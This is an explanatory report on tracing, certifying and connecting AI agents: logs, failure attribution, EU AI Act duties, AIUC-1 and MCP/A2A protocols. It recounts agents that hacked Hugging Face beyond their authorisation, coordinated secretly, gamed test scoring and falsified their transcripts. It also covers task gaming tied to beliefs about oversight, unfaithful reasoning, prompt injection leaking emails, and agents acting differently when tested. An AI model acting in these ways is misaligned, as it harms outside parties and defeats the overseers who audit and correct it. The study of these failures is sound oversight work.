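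Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A sub-agent may need to write out the steps to compare delivery costs across 12 quotes, but it does not need any reasoning to leave a word out of a message. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found similar omissions in models' reasoning on prompts from real users, including a case where the model's prior knowledge overrode an explicit request with no sign of this in the reasoning.

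A better way to find out why an agent did something is to change one condition and run it again. *Why do models task game* took this approach with DeepSeek v4 Pro and found that the model's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected whether it gamed its tasks. The pump firm could give entry 2 to the sub-agent a hundred times, vary the wording, and count how often it omits the voltage. That would require the exact input and the same model version, which is a good reason to log both.

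### Which agent failed, and at which step

Someone still has to find the faulty step, which is hard when a log has thousands of entries. Researchers have therefore tried asking a language model to read the log of a failed task and identify which agent made the decisive mistake, and where. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Chen and colleagues built a second test with much fuller records, drawn from 220 failures of three agent systems.

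| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs (9 steps on average), Zheng and colleagues | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long logs (29 steps on average), Zheng and colleagues | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Full records, Chen and colleagues | 66% | 30% |
| Same failures without inputs or system details, Chen and colleagues | 54% | 17% |

The two studies used different models, so their rows are not directly comparable. The long-log results are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 test cases, so the differences between models on long logs could easily be due to chance. But even the best model failed to identify the exact step in about six out of ten long logs.

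In the full-record test, removing the agents' inputs and system details nearly halved the accuracy in identifying the faulty step. Letting the investigating software rerun parts of the task raised that accuracy only from 30% to 33%. Chen and colleagues also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the fault from the agents' outputs alone. The pump log would have the same weakness without entry 1, because nobody could tell whether the manager had ever specified a voltage.

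The models may already have some of the missing ability. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they processed the logs. For one of these models, the classifier identified the correct step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The classifier needs labelled training examples, and an outside investigator cannot use it on a commercial model whose internal activity the provider keeps private.

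A deeper difficulty is deciding which mistake was decisive. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest error that caused the failure. For the pumps, that is entry 3, where the sub-agent left out the voltage. Chen and colleagues move the blame to a later step if a component there had the job of catching the error and missed it. By that rule, if the firm had told its purchasing agent to check every quote against the instruction, the decisive mistake would be entry 5, and the fault would move from the sub-agent's operator to the firm's own agent, even though the log would be identical.

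Human experts do not fully agree on which agent or step was responsible. When annotators first labelled Chen and colleagues' cases independently, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Automated attribution is probably useful for choosing which entries a person should read first, but it is too unreliable to decide who pays.

### The Hugging Face investigation

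A much larger reconstruction took place in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine its records over six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually frank about what they could not determine from the records.

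The researchers had two main sources. One was about 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used to contact one another, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate those. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

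The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so recovered much of the information that parent identifiers would have given them directly. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also identified the agent that started the main board and another that coordinated much of the work. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that led back to that coordinator. No person had authorised this chain of assignments, and some of the agents recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

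The reasoning was also the best evidence of motive. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in how the test would score them. AI software classified the agents, and the researchers had no time to check the results carefully. The written reasoning may be incomplete, as in the hint experiments, but an agent that writes down an incriminating plan and then carries it out has left fairly strong evidence.

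The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. The falsifications they found were crude tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

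An outside timestamp might have helped show whether the message board had been altered. By July 19, agents had obtained administrator rights that could have let them edit or delete old messages, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The researchers thought tampering was unlikely but could not exclude it. If someone outside OpenAI had held a fingerprint of the board from July 13, the researchers could have used it to check whether messages posted by then had changed.

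There was also far too much to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had been involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the activity, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them.

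The investigators could do this much because one company, OpenAI, ran all the agents, had kept the transcripts and chose to share them. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions in advance and could remove confidential details from the report. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and a court could order the company to disclose more.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires some logging by high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially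 on data protection, can change the period. These duties were postponed and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

A pump-buying agent is probably not high-risk, so these articles would not require the firm to log anything. Even for high-risk systems, the Act specifies little about what logs must contain. It lists fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use and the people who verified a match. Article 12 does not mention parent identifiers or hash chains.

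Six months is also short for a commercial dispute. If the firm stores the pumps over the winter and does not plug one in until the following summer, the company behind the sub-agent may already have deleted entry 3. Regulators can ask a provider for its logs, but the Act gives the pump firm no right to see them.

### Fragments on an open network

An exchange has order records from every member, and a company can log everything that happens on its own network. On the open web, the entries in the pump log would be split among several parties. The firm would have entries 1, 2 and 5, and would have received the report in entry 4. The seller and whoever runs the sub-agent would have the request and offer in entry 3.

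Suppose both companies refuse to share their records. The firm can still prove that it asked for 230-volt pumps and that the quote it received didn't state a voltage. But it can't tell whether the sub-agent failed to ask about the voltage or the seller's agent failed to disclose it, so it doesn't know which company to blame. Either company may have an honest reason for refusing, such as protecting its other customers' prices. A court might order disclosure, but with a seller abroad, the legal fees could exceed the $38,000 price of the pumps.

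Most of the remedy has to be in place before the purchase. Trace Context, a web standard, lets each service pass on a shared trace number and the identifier of the previous step, so that their separate logs can be matched later, but a stranger's software can ignore or change these numbers. Signed receipts are stronger evidence. If the sub-agent and the seller's agent each sign the fingerprint of every message they exchange, and send the firm a copy of the signed fingerprints, neither company can later produce an altered message without being caught. The firm can also require the sub-agent's operator, by contract, to show it the messages themselves after a dispute, though it has much less leverage over a seller it has only just met.

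Complete records create a privacy problem. An agent that manages someone's shopping, email and appointments could leave a log of their illnesses, debts and travel plans. Such a log is valuable to thieves and to any company that wants to profile its customers. EU data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

A firm can delete the text of an entry without breaking a hash chain if the chain contains only a fingerprint of each entry, made from the text plus a long random number. The text and the number sit in separate storage, where the firm can later delete both. Without the random number, anyone could guess a short entry, such as a name, and check whether its fingerprint matched. A bank or other trusted body can separately hold the list that links account codes to people and open it only for a genuine dispute.

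Deleting records still destroys evidence. A log containing only names, times and permissions would protect privacy fairly well, but it could not resolve the pump dispute, because the voltage was in the content of the messages. For business orders like this one, the firm should probably keep the instructions, quotes and agreed terms for as long as anyone could still bring a claim. There is less reason to keep an agent's raw reasoning that long, since it can reveal a great deal and explains less than it appears to. A person whose agent orders medicine might reasonably want all the records deleted once the right package has arrived.

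## Certifying agents and the organisations that run them

Certification is meant to help the pump firm before it places an order, whereas an audit trail helps only after the wrong pumps have arrived. An independent body examines an agent, or the organisation that runs it, and states that it meets a published standard, so the firm does not have to do all the testing itself. What the firm learns depends on what the body examined, and providers use the word "certified" for several quite different examinations.

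### What a certificate can cover

A certificate of legal identity establishes that a company exists and who may act in its name. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible for it and how staff assess risks. AIUC-1 is a private standard that a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. It covers the safeguards and tested behaviour of a particular agent.

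| | Legal identity | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it? | A certificate authority or a registrar of company identifiers | An accredited certification body | AIUC |
| What do they examine? | Company registration, address, and the applicant's right to act for the company | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | Safeguards around a named agent, and its behaviour in tests |
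| How long does it last? | Usually a year or less | Three years, with annual checks | One year, with tests every three months |
| What does it leave out? | The company's competence and everything about its software | Whether any particular agent works | Anything outside the agreed scope, and changes since the last test |

The identity certificate is most useful to the pump seller. One example is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that accredited registrars issue after checking a firm's details against public registers.

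An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages, typically a review of documents and then a check that staff follow them. Annual surveillance audits take about a third as long as the initial review, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits and issue the certificates. The provider of a purchasing agent could pass with an excellent complaints procedure even if the agent fails to account for voltage when it places an order.

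AIUC-1 fits the pump firm's problem more closely. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, says that outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the safeguards. AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

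AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test an agent's use of tools at least every three months, looking for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions outside the agent's scope. The pump agent might well pass, since the firm had authorised it to buy pumps and it used the right tool. The standard also requires quarterly tests for risks that the customer defines, but these would cover a wrong technical specification only if the customer had thought to list it.

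### Testing the purchasing agent

Suppose the provider wants a behavioural certificate for the purchasing agent. The assessor first defines the permitted task, such as buying industrial parts for up to $40,000 an order while meeting every stated requirement. The assessor also records the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and sub-agents. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether the agent built on it is properly controlled. In the pump example, an assessor who gave the agent only complete quotes would never see what it does when a sub-agent leaves out the voltage.

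The tests should therefore include incomplete quotes, along with ordinary orders, reworded instructions, supplier systems that time out, and a cheap pump with the wrong voltage. They should also include a more expensive pump from a seller that pays the provider. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The assessor runs each test many times and reads the logs as well as the final orders, because an agent that ignores the voltage will sometimes buy the right pump by luck.

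The assessor has to fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and a single average is a poor choice. An agent that got a thousand small orders right and one $40,000 order wrong would still do well on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. For the pump agent, the assessor might allow no overspending in the tests and set a maximum rate for wrong specifications. That rate is hard to set because, as Cheong and colleagues point out, agents have no accepted standard of care like the one for human professionals. The error rate of the firm's human buyers would be a sensible starting point, if the firm has measured it.

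The next tests use hostile counterparties. One tester plays a seller's agent that describes 120-volt pumps as "suitable for all markets". Another hides an instruction in a product page, and a third poses as the finance director and urgently asks the agent to pay into a new account. The testers should be free to read the agent's reply and try again, as a fraudster would, because a fixed list of last year's attacks mostly tests whether the provider has seen the list.

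If the agent passes, the certificate should state the exact version, the permitted task, the test dates, any unresolved problems and the expiry date. The agent can carry it as a signed credential for sellers to check.

A certificate for one version of an agent is weak evidence about the next, so changes have to trigger new tests. AIUC's list of triggers includes changes to the model, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, memory and spending authority. It prefers to retest only the affected parts if the provider can show that the rest is unaffected. The FIDO Alliance already grades changes this way when it certifies login products. If a change does not affect the security requirements, the vendor describes it, runs its own conformance tests and receives an addendum to the existing certificate. Minor changes go through a separate process.

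This works less well for agents. If the provider connects the purchasing agent to a new supplier database, the assessor can probably rerun only the quote tests. But a new model could change how the agent does any of its tasks, so it would be hard to show which results still hold. And if tests take place every three months, a model that the provider swaps in the day after a test could run for almost three months with only the provider's own checks.

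### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent completes n test purchases without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 10 failures in 10,000 purchases. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials cannot rule out a rate that high. If each of those 10 failures wasted $38,000, the total loss would be $380,000. A provider that wants to show a rate of no more than one failure in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean trials. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 16 in 10,000.

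Testing alone cannot demonstrate the low failure rates that people expect of dangerous machinery. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same formula, an aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without such an error to show that it meets this target. Aircraft makers rely on analysing the design instead, but nobody can yet analyse a language model's behaviour to that standard. This is a good reason to have the payment system enforce an agent's spending limit, even if the agent scores well on tests.

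An agent is more likely to fail on longer tasks. If a purchase takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of completing the purchase correctly. To complete 99% of purchases, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, which is one error in 2,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that every step is essential, that nothing corrects an error later, and that errors are independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that their errors are independent, and recommends bounds that allow for dependence. Without assuming independence, the success rate of the 20-step purchase could be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors ever fall in the same purchase, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of purchases.

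The 3/n bound has the same weakness. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 different orders, each repeated 30 times. If the agent always handles a given order the same way, the repeats add no information, and the tester effectively has 100 trials. The upper bound is then 3%, or 300 failures in 10,000 purchases instead of 10.

The bound covers only purchases like those in the test, and an attacker can deliberately create different conditions. The 3,000 test sellers may have been ordinary businesses, but a dishonest seller can try thousands of messages until one works and then send it to every copy of the agent. Failures that were too rare to appear in testing can then become frequent. Ordinary changes also make the test less representative, though more slowly, as sellers redesign their catalogues and the firm starts buying different parts.

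The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for benchmarks that narrow the gap between tested and real-world reliability (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

### How reliable agents are now

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents behave, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. They also attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where they could change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent tried every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability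 of 20%, and changed the format of the data.

Each task was scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two hypothetical purchasing agents could both get 80% of orders right but differ in consistency. Agent A handles eight product types perfectly and always fails on two others, so its consistency is 1. Agent B succeeds four times out of five on every type, so its consistency is 0.36. A certificate could exclude the two types Agent A gets wrong, but excluding types wouldn't make Agent B more reliable, and it would get five orders in a row right only about 33% of the time.

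The real agents resembled Agent B, with low consistency across all 15 models. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the GAIA tasks. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many had trouble when the researchers reworded an instruction. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where every model's most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

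These results may be too pessimistic for December 2026. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose developers have since released stronger ones. On the other hand, the researchers did not attack the agents, and they used an AI judge to count violations. Five runs are also too few to find rare failures, since an agent that succeeds at a task five times out of five could still have a true failure rate of up to 45%.

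Agents do worse when someone sets out to mislead them. Cheong and colleagues describe 2026 experiments by Shapira and others in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data, such as bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. Agents also followed hostile instructions planted in a document that outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents and sent unauthorised emails. In one case an agent recognised that it should ask its owner first, but complied anyway. These cases suggest that a certificate based only on tests with polite counterparties is close to worthless for an agent on the open web, though they do not give a failure rate.

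### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. In this assessment, the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

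Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act often involves no independent assessor. Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring. An approved outside assessor, called a notified body, is needed for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require outside approval, such as many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, with extensions after reassessment. That is a long time for an agent whose model may change several times a year. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so whether an agent must be reassessed when its model changes depends on whether the new model counts as one.

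Buying pumps is not on the high-risk list, but a general-purpose agent can also do many tasks that are on it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether this automatically makes tools like ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the answer depends on how the provider presents the system. If the provider markets an agent for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent qualifies as high-risk, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent performing one, such as ranking job applicants.

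Pinsent Masons reports that the draft guidelines treat components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among several sub-agents. According to Arthur Cox, adding a person to approve the decision does not change the classification either. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

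A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. Suppose the software company sells its agent only for purchasing, and the pump firm uses it to screen applicants for a warehouse job. By changing the agent's intended purpose, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to carry out the assessment itself. A manager could cause this unknowingly by giving the agent a one-sentence instruction.

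None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. It also moved the date for AI in Annex I products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

### Should certification be compulsory?

The best argument for making certification compulsory is that it would protect people who never chose the agent. The pump firm can compare certificates before it picks a provider, but a small supplier that receives a hundred mistaken orders had no say in that choice. Under a voluntary scheme, the providers with the worst agents can also choose not to apply. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. A law could similarly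 require certification only for agents that can make large or irreversible commitments on their own.

The obvious objection to compulsory certification is its cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk AI, which is roughly the price of the whole pump order. But a provider can spread the expense over all its customers, and simulated purchases are fairly cheap to repeat. Supporters still need to show that compulsory certification would prevent losses larger than the fees, and nobody can do that convincingly while so few agents have been certified.

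Certification is a heavier expense for small providers than for large ones. At €40,400, it costs about €4 per customer for a provider with 10,000 customers and €4,040 for a newcomer with ten. Large firms can also afford staff to help write the standard. To reduce the disadvantage, the AI Act requires assessment fees to reflect a small provider's size, and a law could exempt agents with low spending limits. A trusted certificate may even help a newcomer attract buyers who would otherwise choose a well-known company, provided that the tests are open to anyone at a reasonable price.

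False assurance seems the hardest objection to answer, because a bad certificate can be worse than none if it leads the firm to stop checking orders. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses both the agent to be certified and the auditor, and that auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff also help clients fix their weaknesses before testing them, whereas the rules for ISO certification bodies bar them from giving management-system advice to the organisations they certify.

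AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because, as insurers, they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is reasonable, but it applies only to losses that AIUC insures, and AIUC receives fees well before most claims. AIUC also discloses its commercial interest, says that certification guarantees nothing, and warns that reliance on a few testers could give many institutions the same false confidence at once. A compulsory scheme could reduce the conflict of interest by having a public body assign the auditors and publish the scope and results of each test.

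Enforcement would still depend on the network. A stock exchange can refuse to connect software that has not passed its tests. On the open web, a regulator can enforce rules against companies that sell agents, but not against everyone who downloads an open model and connects it to a payment account. An online seller could accept large orders only from certified agents, provided its software and the buyer's agent can exchange and read the certificate.

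## Common protocols that let agents work together

Like a certificate, every other safeguard works only if the other side's software can read it. If the pump firm cancels its purchasing agent's mandate in a format the seller's software cannot read, the seller will still accept the order. A refusal also has no effect if it arrives in a field that the other side's software skips.

A protocol is an agreed set of messages that lets programs from different companies communicate. If 50 buyers and 40 sellers built a separate connection for every pair, they would need 2,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each company adapts its software once, for a total of 90 adaptations. The two main protocols for agents are Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects it to other agents.

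### Finding and calling a tool with MCP

In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and the agent's software, called the client, uses them. Suppose the pump firm has an MCP server for its parts catalogue. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the two requests the agent needs.

The client first sends a "tools/list" request. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema listing the fields the tool accepts, their types and which are required. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, such as "find_pump". The client then sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and input values, such as a quantity of 200 and a voltage of 230. The server checks the values, runs the search and returns the result.

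If the model omits a required field, the server can return an error so that the model can correct its call. A seller that offered quotes through an MCP tool with a required voltage field would have caught the sub-agent's omission at 10:12, although the model might then have guessed the voltage.

Each request also includes the tool's name in a header, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, so the firm's network can allow "find_pump" and block "place_order" without reading the rest of the message.

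### The request for quotes in A2A

A2A is built for dealings with an agent whose inner workings the caller cannot see. As the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after both protocols, explains, the caller gets a description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through. Under version 1.0 of the A2A specification, the request for pump quotes could go like this:

1. **Finding the seller.** The sub-agent fetches the seller's Agent Card, a file that usually sits at a standard address on the seller's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for requests, the A2A versions it supports and how callers must log in.
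2. **Sending the request.** The sub-agent logs in and sends a message with its own number and one line of text, "Quote for 200 pumps".
3. **Opening a task.** The seller's agent creates a task, numbers it T-81, and reports its state as "submitted" and then "working".
4. **Asking for details.** The seller's agent could change the state to "input required" and ask which voltage the buyer needs. It doesn't ask, and nothing in A2A obliges it to.
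5. **Returning the result.** The state changes to "completed". The seller's agent attaches an artifact, A2A's term for a finished output, which contains the quote: 200 pumps, $195 each, 120 volts, no returns.
6. **Reporting back.** The sub-agent has been working on a task of its own, T-35, for the purchasing agent. It completes T-35 with an artifact that reads "200 pumps at $195 each".

All these messages comply with A2A. The protocol does not compare the quote in step 5 with the report in step 6, and the purchasing agent never sees T-81.

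A completed task accepts no further messages, so the seller's agent opens a third task when the purchasing agent contacts it to negotiate. The purchase now has three task numbers, with nothing linking them. A message can refer to earlier tasks, but the purchasing agent would first have to get the task number, T-81, from the sub-agent.

### What the two protocols leave out

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
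| Verified identity | The client gives its software's name, unverified; servers can use OAuth to check callers | Signing the Agent Card is optional; each agent decides how callers log in |
| The principal's name | No standard field | No standard field for the caller's principal; the card may name the company behind the agent |
| Limits on authority | A server can restrict which tools a caller may use; no standard spending limit | A card can list the permissions each skill needs; no standard spending limit |
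| Shared transaction identifier | None required; software can pass along a trace number | A task number, which covers only one caller and one agent |
| Revocation | Left to the system that issued the permission | A caller can ask to cancel a task, with no guarantee; withdrawing a permission is left to others |
| Evidence for disputes | No signed receipts | A task history, but the agent doing the task decides which messages to keep |

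Many of these omissions are deliberate. The designers left identity and permissions to existing standards such as OAuth so that companies could keep their current systems. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and leaves enforcement to developers. This is reasonable inside one company, but two parties who don't know each other may have implemented quite different safeguards.

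A2A lets an agent ask for permission in the middle of a task. Suppose a seller wants a $600 deposit to hold its price, and the sub-agent may pay at most $500. The sub-agent changes the status of T-35 to "authorisation required", and the request can pass up the delegation chain to the purchasing manager. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A does not define what the manager's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The current A2A draft only forbids agents to assume that the approval extends to later messages in the same task.

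AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, suggests a signed approval that names the task, the permitted action and an expiry time, but it does not issue such approvals yet. AGNTCY also notes that an A2A request has no field for the action the caller wants. The receiving agent has to infer the action from the text, so there is no definite value to check against a rule such as "may request quotes but not buy".

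The firm could supply missing fields through an A2A extension, which lets agents attach extra data to a message. However, an agent that does not support an extension should ignore it and continue, unless its own card marks the extension as required. The firm could therefore attach the condition "must be returnable" and receive a normal-looking reply from an agent that had ignored the condition.

Ignoring unknown fields helps old and new software work together, and is harmless when a field contains, say, a map location. If the field limits an agent's authority, refusing the request would be much safer. Until the rule changes, the firm's agent should check that the seller's card lists the extension before relying on it.

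### Agreeing on format and agreeing on meaning

Two systems may interpret the same field differently even when both can read it. In MCP's documentation, one sample weather tool returns "72°F" as text, while another returns the temperature as a number and mentions Celsius only in the field's description. A server that entered 72 in the numeric field to mean 72°F would pass the format check but report the temperature as 72°C.

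Suppose the pump quote has a required voltage field, and the seller fills in 230. The firm is in Europe, where mains power is 230 volts at 50 hertz, but the seller's pumps are American models rated for 230 volts at 60 hertz. The voltages match, but on a 50-hertz supply the motors would turn about a sixth more slowly and might overheat. The form needed a frequency field, and neither agent had a reason to notice that it was missing.

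"Returnable: yes" is even less precise. The firm may take it to mean a full refund within 30 days, while the seller means that it accepts only unopened boxes within 14 days and charges a 25% restocking fee. On a $38,000 order, that fee would be $9,500. The refundability field in an AP2 mandate is ambiguous in the same way.

More detailed vocabularies leave people less to disagree about. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things on web pages, splits a return policy into separate fields for the number of days, the fees and the condition of the goods. People can still disagree about whether a pump plugged in once counts as new.

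Language models make exact vocabularies less necessary, because an agent can read the seller's terms, notice the restocking fee and ask about it. Older software stopped when a field did not match. But a model can also fill a gap with a plausible guess and continue, so the misunderstanding may stay hidden until the pumps arrive.

### FIPA's attempt to define meaning

Researchers tried to solve this problem long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, developed a communication language with 22 types of message, including "inform", "request" and "propose". The sender could specify which vocabulary a message used, and the receiving agent could reply "not-understood" instead of ignoring the parts it could not interpret.

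FIPA also gave each type of message a formal meaning, based on what the agents believed and intended. For agent i to inform agent j of a statement φ, this condition had to hold:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

B stands for "believes". Bifⱼφ means that j believes φ to be true or false, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but thinks one is more likely. In words, the sender must believe the statement and must not believe that the recipient already has a view on it. The sender must also intend the recipient to come to believe it.

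Suppose the seller's agent informs the buyer that its pumps run on 230 volts, but they need 120. The agent complied with the standard if it believed this because the catalogue was out of date, but broke the standard if it knew the voltage was wrong. The message is identical in both cases, so the buyer cannot tell which happened.

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge argued in 1998 that even access to an agent's program might not reveal what the agent believes, because there is no general way to work that out for an arbitrary program. Today's agents often write out their reasoning, but the experiments with hints showed that this reasoning can leave out things that influenced them.

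Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, proposed in the same year that standards should define messages by the public commitments they create. For example, "returnable" could commit the seller to take back any pump within 30 days for a full refund. Anyone with the messages and the delivery records could check whether the seller had kept that commitment, without knowing what its agent believed. This seems the better basis for commerce, since the buyer mainly needs its money back.

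### Who writes the standards

Anthropic created MCP, and Google created A2A. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, when it set up the foundation within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI, Block and others. A2A joined on August 17, 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) says having both protocols under one foundation could make it easier for businesses to switch between AI providers.

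The foundation's members include large users of agents as well as companies that sell them. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Huawei among the 97 members that joined in February. A firm that buys pumps and its small suppliers are less likely to spare an employee for standards meetings, though they will have to deal with whatever the protocols leave out.

Both protocols are widely used. Developers download the main software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) nearly half a billion times a month, and more than 150 organisations back A2A, though they may not all use it. MCP's maintainers now plan two releases a year, with the next due on March 30, 2027. Proposals that are not ready will be held for a later release. This makes upgrades easier to plan, but a needed safeguard that misses one deadline may take another six months to arrive.

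NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, supports industry-led standards, open protocols that their users maintain, and research on agent security and identity. It does not give NIST the power to make anyone adopt a protocol. For a separate NIST project on identity, Booth and colleagues list MCP among the standards they might use. They do not list A2A, an omission that fits the project's focus on agents inside a single organisation. The harder problem of dealing with a stranger's agent is still left mostly to the foundation and its members.

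### One imposed format, or many connections

The operator of a closed network can settle much of this by imposing rules. It can make the voltage and frequency fields compulsory, define "returnable", test members' software before connecting it, and set a date for everyone to upgrade. It can also disconnect a member whose agent misbehaves. However, change is slower because a supplier who needs a new field has to persuade the operator first.

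On an open network, nobody can set such a date. A2A agents must reject a request in a version they do not support, and the specification advises against automatic fallback to an older version, which can silently remove features. MCP users are promised at least twelve months' notice before a feature is dropped. Several payment protocols also compete, so a seller may have to support more than one or turn some buyers away.

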